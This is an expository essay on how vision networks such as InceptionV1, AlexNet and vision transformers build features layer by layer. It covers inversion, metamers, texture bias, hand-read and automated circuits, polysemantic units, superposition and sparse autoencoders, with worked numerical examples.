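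In the later paper *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on images of places. Two layers before the end, the channels matched 25 kinds of part, the most of any layer, and 28 classes of object. In the last convolutional layer, they matched 22 kinds of part and 51 classes of object. This fits the idea that parts come before objects, although the difference between 25 and 22 parts is small.

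One channel in the last layer detected aeroplanes, even though the training set had no label for them. Its labels did include "runway" and "hangar", and aeroplanes presumably helped to distinguish these places from others. The channel alone separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ImageNet is a different collection of photographs, so this result is better evidence of an object feature than an overlap score on images like those in the training set.

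What a layer detects depends on the network's training task as well as the layer's depth. Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNets, or similar networks, trained on different tasks. The networks trained without human labels, for example by predicting the order of video frames, had many texture detectors in the fifth layer but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour in greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colour as input.

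### Reconstructing a picture from a layer

Labels identify what a layer responds to but not what it has lost. Inversion, the method that Mahendran and Vedaldi used to reconstruct a photograph from a layer's activations, can reveal the loss. It minimises the gap between the image's activations, Φ(*x*), and the photograph's, Φ₀, plus a regulariser *R*:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert^2} + R(x)$$

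If two searches end in different images with nearly the same activations, the layer has discarded the difference between them. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, several layers retained enough information for a photographically accurate reconstruction. The 1,000 numbers that the network computes just before its final probabilities retained much less. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed five visibly different reconstructions from one set of these numbers and noted that they are practically equivalent to the network. They concluded that the network gradually builds up invariance. Their follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, reported the same for AlexNet and two other networks, one of them much deeper.

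Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the reconstruction. It learned from ImageNet photographs and their activations, and aimed to make its pictures as close as possible to the originals, pixel by pixel. The best answer to that task is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the activations:

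$$\hat{x}(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, x \mid \Phi(x) = \Phi_0 \,\big]$$

Where those images agree, the average is sharp, and where they differ, it is blurred.

Two methods of reconstructing images from AlexNet's late layers gave apparently conflicting results. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions lost colours and positions completely, while Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered both approximately, even from the last layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions gradually lost fine detail through the five convolutional layers. The error roughly doubled at the next layer, the first of three that combine information from the whole picture.

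A two-pixel example shows how both results can be right. Suppose a layer keeps only the sum of the two pixels, and that sum is 1. A search biased towards smooth images returns (0.5, 0.5). But if three quarters of the training photographs with this sum are (0.9, 0.1) and the rest are (0.1, 0.9), a trained network returns their average, (0.7, 0.3). The average indicates that the first pixel was probably lighter. That information comes partly from the layer's sum and partly from the training photographs.

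Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a network to reconstruct photographs from older, hand-designed features that contained no colour information. It often still made grass green and the sky blue, because it had learned those colours in training. A correct colour in a reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the layer retained it. Colours that can't be guessed from the rest of the scene, such as the colour of a car, are stronger evidence.

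They also checked whether the late layers are simply too small to hold the detail, by training AlexNet itself to reconstruct images. It was then possible to reconstruct images almost perfectly from the fifth layer. So the ordinary network discards much of the detail because of what it learned to do, not because its late layers are too small.

### Metamers, or images that a network treats as equal

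In colour science, metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same to a person. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks. They started from noise and changed it until the activations it produced in a chosen layer closely matched those produced by a photograph. They did not add a penalty to make the result look natural.

If the noise in the two-pixel example starts at (0.2, 0.4), with a sum of 0.6, the search raises both pixels equally and stops at (0.4, 0.6), where the sum is 1. The layer's activation is the same as for (0.9, 0.1), but the contrast between the pixels is weaker and reversed.

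Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early layers almost as well as the photographs. Their accuracy fell for metamers from deeper layers, and was close to chance (one in 16) for the late layers of most ordinary networks. The networks still put these images in the right category, because Feather and colleagues kept only metamers that the networks classified correctly.

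Late layers ignore variation that people ignore, such as changes in lighting or position, but they also ignore differences that make an object unrecognisable to people. This is why their metamers don't look like the right object to us. Buckner's theory explains how a network comes to tolerate the variation that a task requires it to overcome, but these metamers show that late layers tolerate much more than that.

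Some of this extra tolerance is specific to each network, since metamers that people couldn't recognise were often unrecognisable to other networks too. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Invariance increases with depth, but only some of it is what people mean by abstraction.

### Texture, shape and small patches

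Even if late layers detect objects, the network may identify those objects more by texture than by shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested this by using style transfer to make images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22% of ResNet-50's. GoogLeNet's answers also matched the texture more often than the shape.

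ResNet-50 chose shape about 81% of the time after training on versions of ImageNet with randomly painted surfaces, which made texture useless. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to rely on shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet photographs doesn't require it.

Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, continued training it on places, and tracked which concept each of the 256 channels in its fifth layer detected. The concept stayed the same in 139 channels and changed in 117. Among those that changed, the old and new concepts were similar types of object in only 13, but shared a shape in 47, a texture in 31 and a colour in 18. One channel that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. This suggests that it depended on an appearance that some dogs share with falling water, rather than representing a kind of animal, as the name "dog detector" would imply.

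Classifiers can also do well without using the arrangement of an image's parts. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge (2019) built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process small patches separately and add up the evidence for each class, so shuffling the patches would not change the result. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, a BagNet put the right class in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs, about two percentage points below a single InceptionV1 with one crop of each photograph.

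A unit in InceptionV1 covers 19 pixels in conv2d2 and 59 in mixed3a, so a 33-pixel patch is between the two. Local details at that scale contain nearly enough information to match the whole network's accuracy. InceptionV1's later layers could still represent larger arrangements, but high accuracy on ImageNet is poor evidence that they do.

Newer models rely more on shape. ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights that Google presented in 2023, chose shape in 87% of conflicts. In 2025, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues presented tests of models that accept both images and text. These models often chose shape more than the image-processing networks inside them did, and in one case rewording the question could move the share of shape answers from 49% to 72%. None of the models they tested reached the human figure. Because wording affects the result, a single percentage can't fully describe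 what the visual features contain.

Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) questioned the original test because it forces a choice between cues. A network that classifies by texture when the cues conflict may still use shape when they agree. Their own test removed shape, texture or colour information from images and measured how much accuracy fell. By this measure, convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning small outlines and details, and newer networks depended on it less. This is compatible with the BagNet results, where small patches contained enough information for good accuracy. Both results suggest that older networks were weak mainly at combining details across the whole object, and that "texture-biased" describes them only roughly.

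Neuroscientists have asked similar questions about the primate visual system. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang warns that researchers who choose the test pictures may name a cell a "cat neuron" and miss the pattern that excites it most. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead used image generators guided by the neurons' responses, a biological counterpart of activation maximisation. The title of their 2026 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* summarises the result: "Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy". A manifold here is roughly a continuous family of images. The work suggests that a simple division between texture and objects may be too crude for brains as well. Like the methods for artificial networks, it is limited to pictures that the generator can produce.

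### The order of features in vision transformers

Amin Ghiasi and colleagues (2022) applied feature visualisation to vision transformers and found that early layers responded to edges, colours and textures, and late layers to objects. This order is familiar, although nothing in a transformer's structure forces small patterns to come before large ones. They got clear images from units in the part of each layer that processes patches one at a time, but not from the numbers used to compute attention. Each patch retained information about its own location until the last layer, which spread information across all the patches.

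*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines the order in much more detail. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of three transformers: one trained with ImageNet labels, one from CLIP and one from DINOv2. They then sorted 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, into categories by hand. For the transformer trained with labels, colours and lines were common in the early layers, and object parts and whole objects in the later ones.

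They also checked whether these features were easier to understand than single units. Raters judged 640 examples per layer without knowing which were features and which were units, and 16 people from outside the field repeated the test. Both groups found the features clearer than the units in every layer. Clarity was lower in the middle of the network, where some features responded to things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. Describing the layers as a sequence from edges to objects leaves out such features, which have no obvious place in it.

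Some features closely resembled those of convolutional networks, such as second-layer curve detectors that each responded at a particular angle and together covered all angles. Others depended on the transformer's division of the image into patches. One first-layer feature responded to an L-shaped corner only if the corner fitted within a single patch. Other features responded to particular rows, columns or patches, whatever the image contained there. One later feature responded to the foreheads of many different animals. Tolerance to position and appearance therefore increased with depth in the transformer too, though it started lower than in InceptionV1, whose filters apply the same weights everywhere from the first layer.

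The researchers then looked for the features that contributed most to each classification. Their "residual replacement model" stands in for the transformer. It describes the network as features connected from one layer to the next, taken from the residual stream, the running set of numbers that every layer reads and updates. To find a circuit for an image, they proceeded backwards:

1. In the last layer, pick the features with the largest estimated effect on the score for the chosen class.
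2. In the layer before, pick the features with the largest estimated effect on that score through the features already chosen.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

They tested how much of the network's behaviour a circuit reproduces with a measure called faithfulness. If *m* is the class's logit minus the average logit, *C* the circuit, *G* the full model and ∅ an empty circuit, then

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

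Suppose the full model gives 10, an empty circuit gives 2 and the circuit gives 9. Its faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. The figures below average over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs:

| Circuit | Trained with labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen at random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Single units, best method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, best method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

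A circuit can score highly just by producing the right output, so the researchers also tested the connections inside it. When they removed a circuit's features in one layer, the activations of its features in later layers fell by about 54% on average. When they removed randomly chosen features instead, the fall was 31 to 36%. The difference is evidence that early features help produce later ones, which a list of features by layer can't show.

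However, the circuits leave out spatial arrangement, because the researchers averaged each feature's activation over all the patches to keep the circuits small. A circuit can show that a forehead feature contributed to the answer, but not whether the forehead had to be above the eyes.

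## How later features are assembled from earlier ones

In a convolutional network, the weights record where one feature has to be in relation to another. A researcher can read the weights between channels to find out whether a head detector needs eyes above a snout or responds to eyes and a snout in any arrangement. A set of features together with the weights between them is called a circuit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that people can study circuits one weight at a time, and that many are understandable algorithms. Such circuits show more directly than any picture of a single unit that later features are built from earlier ones.

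### Reading a circuit from the weights

Before the ReLU step, the activation of channel *d* at row *i* and column *j* is

$$s_{i,j,d} = b_d + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} W_{u,v,c,d}\; a_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c}$$

Here *c* runs over the channels of the earlier layer, and *u* and *v* run over the positions that the filter covers. For each pair of earlier and later channels, the weights *W* form a small grid, such as 5 × 5. Each weight determines how much detecting feature *c* at that relative position raises the later channel's activation, or lowers it if the weight is negative.

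The reading goes as follows:

1. Work out what the channels in both layers respond to, using optimised images, photographs and, where possible, drawings.
2. Choose a later channel and find the earlier channels with the largest weights to it.
3. Look at each grid of weights as a small picture, and note where the positive and negative weights are.
4. Predict how the later channel will respond to new images, or what will change if someone edits the weights, and test the prediction.

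The later steps all depend on the first. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared the task to reading a program whose variables have lost their meaning. His team often used optimised images as the variable names.

The published grids also simplify the network. Mixed3a has 256 channels, so a mixed3b channel with a 5 × 5 filter has 25 × 256 = 6,400 incoming weights. Readers look at the few earlier channels with large weights, but Olah and colleagues acknowledged that there were also many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

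InceptionV1 also computes its 5 × 5 filters in two stages. A 1 × 1 filter first reduces the number of channels, and the 5 × 5 filter then works on the result. The grids show the product of the two stages' weights, which ignores the ReLU between them. Suppose an edge channel has a weight of −1 to an intermediate channel, which has a weight of +2 to a curve channel. The product is −2, which suggests that the edge channel suppresses the curve channel. But if nothing else excites the intermediate channel, the ReLU keeps it at zero and the edge channel has no effect.

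### Curves from lines and smaller curves

Mixed3b has ten channels that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) reports simpler, related channels in earlier layers. Some channels in conv2d2 respond to several small curves nested inside one another, and others to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. Mixed3a has proper curve detectors, but unlike those in mixed3b, they also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees.

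The weights show how the last step works. In the grid of weights connecting a mixed3a curve channel to a mixed3b curve channel with the same orientation, the strong positive weights form a curve. At each point along the larger curve, the mixed3b channel's activation rises if mixed3a has detected a small curve running in the right direction. Mixed3a channels for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the activation. The pattern of weights rotates with the curve that each mixed3b channel detects, a property Olah and colleagues call equivariance.

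The curve circuit is a clear example of composition, and the curve detectors it produces are also partly invariant. When Cammarata and colleagues tested these channels on artificial curves, they responded to curves with a wide range of radii and largely ignored colour and brightness. Each channel remained selective for orientation, so no single channel detects curves in general.

The curve work also avoids a weakness of many visualisation studies, which look only at the images that excite a unit most. Cammarata took more than 800 images from across the activation range of unit 379 in mixed3b and sorted them by hand without seeing their activations. The strongest activations came from images with clear curves, while weaker ones came from a mixture. The unit was active for about 11% of image patches, usually weakly. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation.

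The researchers attributed much of the remainder to labelling mistakes and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That may be right, but Cammarata was one of the researchers and the only labeller, so a second labeller would have made the figure more reliable. The drawings also showed that the unit's invariance was limited, since barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations.

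By mixed4a it becomes hard to say whether a channel detects a shape or an object. Unit 406 looks like another detector of upward curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles, though they admitted this was a judgement call.

### Writing the curve detectors by hand

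If the account of the curve circuit is right, someone should be able to use it to build curve detectors without training a network. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this by setting the weights by hand, following the rules they had found in InceptionV1. The artificial and learned channels responded in approximately the same way to the same drawn curves, across a range of radii and orientations.

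The artificial version covers hundreds of units in five layers, and Olah described the program that sets its weights as a small Python script. The artificial version is the strongest check on any of the three circuits, because misreading the weights would probably have produced channels that respond to the wrong things. It also relies less on optimised images, which can mislead. Such an image may have suggested the name "curve detector", but the artificial channels had to respond correctly to drawings made independently of that image.

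The comparison shows that the rules are enough to produce this behaviour on drawn curves, but it can't rule out that the learned channels do more. Their many small weights may matter for photographs that look nothing like drawn curves.

### Dog heads facing left and right

InceptionV1's dog-head circuit spans four layers. Three of them contain two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the channels of one pathway have negative weights to those of the other. The circuit ends in channels that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

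A network could respond to both directions more simply, by adding up the evidence for eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear. To compare the two designs, write *L* for the evidence that a head faces left and *R* for the evidence that it faces right. With separate pathways that suppress each other, the final activation is

$$u = \max(0,\ L - R) + \max(0,\ R - L)$$

| Image | *L* | *R* | Separate pathways | Simple sum, *L* + *R* |
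|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Jumble of parts that fits both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Both designs treat the two directions alike, but the simple sum responds most strongly to the jumble. InceptionV1 is probably somewhere between the two. Olah and colleagues noted that eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head channels without going through the left and right pathways.

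Some channels respond to a head together with a neck, and their grids of weights favour a head only on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, the areas of positive weight extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts meet at the same point.

This circuit is invariant to the direction a dog faces, and it achieves this by composition. The max-pooling in Buckner's account would not turn a left-facing head into a right-facing one, so the network instead detects the two cases separately and combines them in a weighted sum. A channel that covers both directions is not necessarily general, because it might still respond to only a few breeds.

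To test this circuit, Olah's team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, and he reported in his talk that the network then misclassified animals facing right. This is good evidence that the network uses the pathway, since removing a channel that was merely active for such pictures would not have caused these errors.

### Windows above and wheels below

Unit 447 in mixed4c responds to cars. Its weights favour windows at the top of the filter's area and wheels at the bottom. In a simplified version, windows at the top and wheels at the bottom each have a weight of +1, while windows at the bottom and wheels at the top each have a weight of −1. If each part present has a strength of 2, an upright car scores (1 × 2) + (1 × 2) = 4. An upside-down car scores (−1 × 2) + (−1 × 2) = −4, which ReLU sets to 0.

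The last column of the table shows a detector that has the same parts but ignores their positions, because all its weights are +1:

| Image | Weighted sum | After ReLU | All weights +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Upside-down car | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| Car with its wheels hidden | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Windows above and below, as on a building | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The constant *b* determines how strictly the detector requires both parts. With *b* = −3, the upright car still scores 1, but the car with hidden wheels scores −1, which becomes 0.

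This is composition in the full sense, with parts in a particular arrangement. The BagNet results did not settle whether InceptionV1 represents such arrangements. The weights of unit 447 show that it represents at least this one, but not how much the final score for a car class depends on it. Representing an arrangement can also reduce invariance, since this detector stops responding when the car is upside down, while one that responded to the parts in any arrangement would not.

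The circuit becomes harder to follow in the next layer, where InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several channels that mainly respond to dogs.

### Combining units within one layer

Researchers can also combine units directly, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did to make the black-and-white mosaic in *Feature Visualization*. They compared the result to arithmetic with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Adding and subtracting these vectors can produce the vector for a related word.

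To see how two units interact, they optimised one image for both. They also interpolated between units, which means moving the target gradually from the first activation to the second:

$$x_t^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, (1-t)\, a_1(x) + t\, a_2(x) \,\big], \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Consider again a two-pixel image of length 1. Unit 1 has weights (4, −3), and unit 2 has weights (3, 4):

| *t* | Best image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
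|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, −0.60) | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | (0.95, −0.32) | 4.74 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | (0.99, 0.14) | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| 0.75 | (0.82, 0.57) | 1.58 | 4.74 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 | 5.00 |

At the halfway point, where the best image is the same as for simple addition, each unit reaches about 71% of its maximum. The images change smoothly because of the objective, and would do so for these two units whether or not any later layer used them together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also made their published InceptionV1 sequences smoother by adding a term that encouraged neighbouring images to produce similar activations in earlier layers, and by letting the images share some of their underlying parameters.

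A black-and-white mosaic shows that one image can excite both units and that the patterns they respond to combine in a way people can recognise. To show that the network also assembles a later feature from the two, a researcher would need to find a later channel with positive weights from both, as the car unit has from the window and wheel units.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also wrote that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions. They found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units, and the examples they printed were hand-picked. Their examples of combined units use two at a time, while an ordinary photograph activates hundreds.

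### Objections to the hand-read circuits

The researchers hand-picked the three circuits from a network whose units they mostly did not yet understand, so these circuits may be unusually clear. Olah and colleagues replied that claims about small circuits can at least be proved wrong, because a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing it. This answers the charge that the work is storytelling, but not the worry about selection, because we can't infer from three confirmed circuits what share of the others would pass the same tests.

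Another objection is that the circuits come from one network designed in 2014. Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a hypothesis they call universality. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet as well as in InceptionV1, and had seen a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on places, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. Channels in two networks may also respond to the same photographs for different reasons. For example, a fur detector and a dog-body detector might both respond to photographs of dogs.

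In many networks, including some trained on places, curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve. *Curve Detectors* calls this "combing" and offers several explanations without choosing between them. Because nobody expected this shared quirk, it makes coincidence less likely and is better evidence than a shared name that the features are similar. Researchers later found curve detectors in a vision transformer, which extends the pattern beyond convolutional networks. However, all these examples are simple features, and finding the same feature in two networks doesn't establish that both assemble it in the same way. Researchers would also have to compare the weights.

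The broadest objection is that features may be misnamed. If an optimised image makes a channel look like a wheel detector when it really detects dark circles, the car circuit's arithmetic is unchanged, but the circuit should be described as a rule about windows above dark circles. For this reason, Olah and colleagues relied on several kinds of evidence. For curves, they used photographs, drawings, rotated images, the incoming and outgoing weights, and a hand-written version of the detector, as well as optimised images. They had fewer checks for later features. Drawing a synthetic wheel in every realistic form is difficult, and nobody has written a dog-head detector by hand from the rules of its circuit, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves.

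Single channels may also be the wrong parts to name in a circuit. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues noticed that the ten curve channels in mixed3b leave gaps between some orientations, and found that channels responding to two different curves help to fill them. A circuit diagram made only of single channels would also omit the additional curve features reported in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, although curve detectors are the best-studied family of features in the best-studied network.

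### Automated searches for circuits

Reading weights by hand takes too long for large networks, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) hypothesises that a small part of a trained network can approximate any one feature. It scores the network's connections by their importance to the feature and removes the least important. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies a similar method to AlexNet's 1,000 class units. The circuits needed a median of 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned network's score on a measure of how well a circuit could replace the original unit.

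Later methods search for circuits, the parts of a network that recognise a concept. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues extracted circuits from vision networks in 2024 and showed that editing them could change the networks' predictions. Their method builds one circuit from a few example images, so that circuit merges whatever the examples have in common. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) instead searches for a separate circuit for each finer concept.

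Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) presented a method for vision transformers, Vi-CD, in *Seeing Through Circuits*. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and the blocks that process patches one at a time. The edges are the contributions that each node makes to later ones. To find the circuit for a class, the method works as follows:

1. Take 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly. For each, use a copy in which another program has removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background.
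2. Run the network on both versions and record what every edge carries.
3. For one edge, replace what it carries for the original with what it carries for the copy.
4. If the score for the class hardly changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the edge and keep it in the circuit. Then go on to the next edge.

Suppose one edge carries a value of 5 for a photograph of a zebra and 1 for the same scene without the zebra, while another edge carries 3 for both. Replacing the second edge's value in one image with its value from the other changes nothing, so the method removes that edge. Because both images have the same background, the method tends to exclude edges that carry only background information.

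In a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the circuit for each class kept fewer than 10% of the edges and still classified photographs of that class almost perfectly. The circuits for the two corgi breeds overlapped much more with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which overlapped most with those for rifles. We would expect this if related categories share intermediate features, such as a general dog feature, but the edges don't show what those features are.

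The search found somewhat different circuits when Żukowska and colleagues repeated it for the same class with different photographs. The intersection over union of the circuits' edges was 0.6 to 0.8, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 75% to 89% of their edges. The researchers concluded that the network has several overlapping ways to reach the same result. That is plausible, but some of the differences could also come from the particular photographs.

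Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) dealt with this second possibility in *Certified Circuits*. They ran a discovery method 1,000 times on random subsets of the example photographs, leaving out each photograph with 60% probability. They included a channel in the circuit only if the method selected it with a probability above 95%. These settings mathematically guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or swapping any one photograph would not change the decision about that channel.

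For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the resulting circuits kept 34% of the channels and correctly classified 95% of the photographs of their own class, while ordinary circuits kept 70% of the channels and correctly classified 83%. In the circuit for digital watches, the stable channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists. Manually interpreted circuits may also include channels that respond to things that merely accompany an object.

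The full network scored only 78% on the same measure, so a higher score can't simply mean that a circuit copies the network more faithfully. The test uses only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that answered "digital watch" for every image would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues also measured accuracy on the target class, but they report that joining class circuits produced a network that could tell two classes apart without further training. A circuit that always gave the same answer could not help a network do this.

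These searches rely less on hand-picked examples, since Anani and colleagues chose 100 classes at random and Żukowska and colleagues covered every ImageNet class. They also extend circuit research to newer networks. But they output a list of channels or connections, and a person still has to work out what each one does. Neither method produces a rule as readable as "windows above, wheels below", so the clearest evidence that a vision network assembles parts in a particular arrangement still comes from InceptionV1.

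## Units that respond to several kinds of thing

Unit 55 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, foxes and the fronts of cars. Researchers need a name for each part of a circuit diagram, but for years nobody found a good one for this unit. It became the standard example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of thing.

When a unit responds to both cats and cars, the two may have nothing in common. In that case, the unit does not stand for any concept, and the network must represent cats and cars in some other way. Alternatively, cats and cars may share a property that people overlooked, and the unit may be more general than "cat" or "car". Most researchers accepted the first explanation, which Nick Cammarata had helped to establish. In October 2026, he argued for the second in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

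### Why the mixture looked arbitrary

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that unit 55 responds to both cats and cars, not to something they have in common. In a diverse set of images optimised for the unit, they saw the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny front of a car, but no subtle shared feature.

The whiskers and headlights in these images don't establish that the unit responds to cats and cars separately. The search adds any detail that raises the activation, so both could appear even if the unit responds mainly to a shape that the two images share. The researchers also had to notice any such shape themselves, which is harder when whiskers draw attention to the cat.

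The second piece of evidence came from the weights. The car feature of unit 447 in mixed4c seemed to spread over several mixed4d channels that mainly respond to dogs. The network already had a clean car detector, so the mixing didn't look like a failure to separate cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called this arrangement superposition and suggested that it saved units. Dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place, so a later layer could still distinguish which of them had activated the channels.

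The idea led many researchers to stop naming single units and look for features in other directions of activation space. Anthropic (2023) began a study of language models by citing the unit that responds to both cats and cars, and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units but needs to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. If *x*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *d*ᵢ is its direction, the layer's activations are the sum of the active directions:

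$$h = \sum_i x_i\, d_i$$

A later unit can read feature *j* by measuring how far *h* lies along *d*ⱼ:

$$r_j = d_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The last term is interference from the other features. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each active feature subtracts half its strength from the readings for the other two:

| Active features | First reading | Second reading | Third reading |
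|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero and leaves the correct answer. When two are active, both can still be detected, but at half strength. When all three are active, the layer's activations are the same as when none are.

This works well only if the features are rare. If each appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain two or more. If each appears in 30% of images, about a third do.

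Single units in such a layer look polysemantic. If the three directions are rotated so that cat faces lie at 45 degrees, wheels at 165 and car fronts at 285, the first unit takes the value 0.71 for a cat face, 0.26 for a car front and −0.97 for a wheel. A researcher who looked only at images with positive values would see both cat faces and car fronts, with no apparent reason for the mixture.

The number of features a layer can represent depends on how much interference later layers can tolerate. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two units that represent five concepts, where activating "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". Layers with more dimensions can represent far more features. Mixed4e has 832 channels, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by only about 0.035. These overlaps add up when many features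 are active. With 20 unrelated features active at full strength, the typical error in another feature's reading is about 0.15, and with 200 it is nearly 0.5.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more features than they had units when the features were rare. Some of the features formed regular shapes, including triangles and pentagons. This shows that training can produce superposition, but not whether superposition produced unit 55.

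### Random directions and the rotation test

If features can lie in any direction, a single unit may be no more meaningful than a random mixture of units. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and others compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that lay furthest along random directions in the same layers. The images for each unit or direction seemed to have something recognisable in common. They concluded that meaning belongs to the layer's activation space as a whole rather than to individual units.

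Bau and colleagues tested this more strictly in *Network Dissection*. They randomly rotated the activation space of the fifth layer, which has 256 channels, in an AlexNet trained on places. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. The rotated axes matched about 80% fewer different labelled concepts than the original axes did. If interpretable features lay in most directions, the two sets of axes should have matched equally many.

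A two-unit layer shows how this can happen. If one unit detects dogs and the other detects cars, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis that measures (dog + car)/√2 and another that measures (car − dog)/√2. If a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a car each activate their own unit at 1, both reach 0.71 on the first axis, so that axis is polysemantic even though each original unit responded to only one kind of thing.

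Units have a special role in the network because ReLU acts on each one separately. It sets a unit to zero when that unit's input is negative, whatever the values of the other units, but it doesn't do this to an arbitrary mixture of units. Training can therefore benefit from aligning a feature with a single unit.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Szegedy and others looked at the few images that activated a direction most strongly and asked whether they shared a theme, which is easy to find in a handful of pictures. Bau and colleagues tested whether a direction marked the right regions across a whole labelled dataset. Their test could miss a meaningful direction that had no label, but this was equally true for the original units. Their result is good evidence that units are easier to interpret than random directions, but it doesn't show that units are the best directions available.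 Researchers who train sparse autoencoders try to find better ones.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. An encoder computes the strength of each feature from a layer's activations *h*, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild those activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training reduces the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

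$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The researcher chooses how many features the dictionary has, usually many more than the layer has units. The penalty makes the autoencoder use only a few of these features for each image.

In the example with three features, the first two together give the activations (0.5, 0.87). The dictionary can rebuild these exactly with strengths (1, 1, 0), but also with (2, 2, 1), since equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first set of strengths and 0.5 for the second, so it favours the true answer. A real encoder only approximates the true strengths, because it computes each one with a single weighted sum and a ReLU, which can't give the first feature the same strength whether it occurs alone, with the second or with the third.

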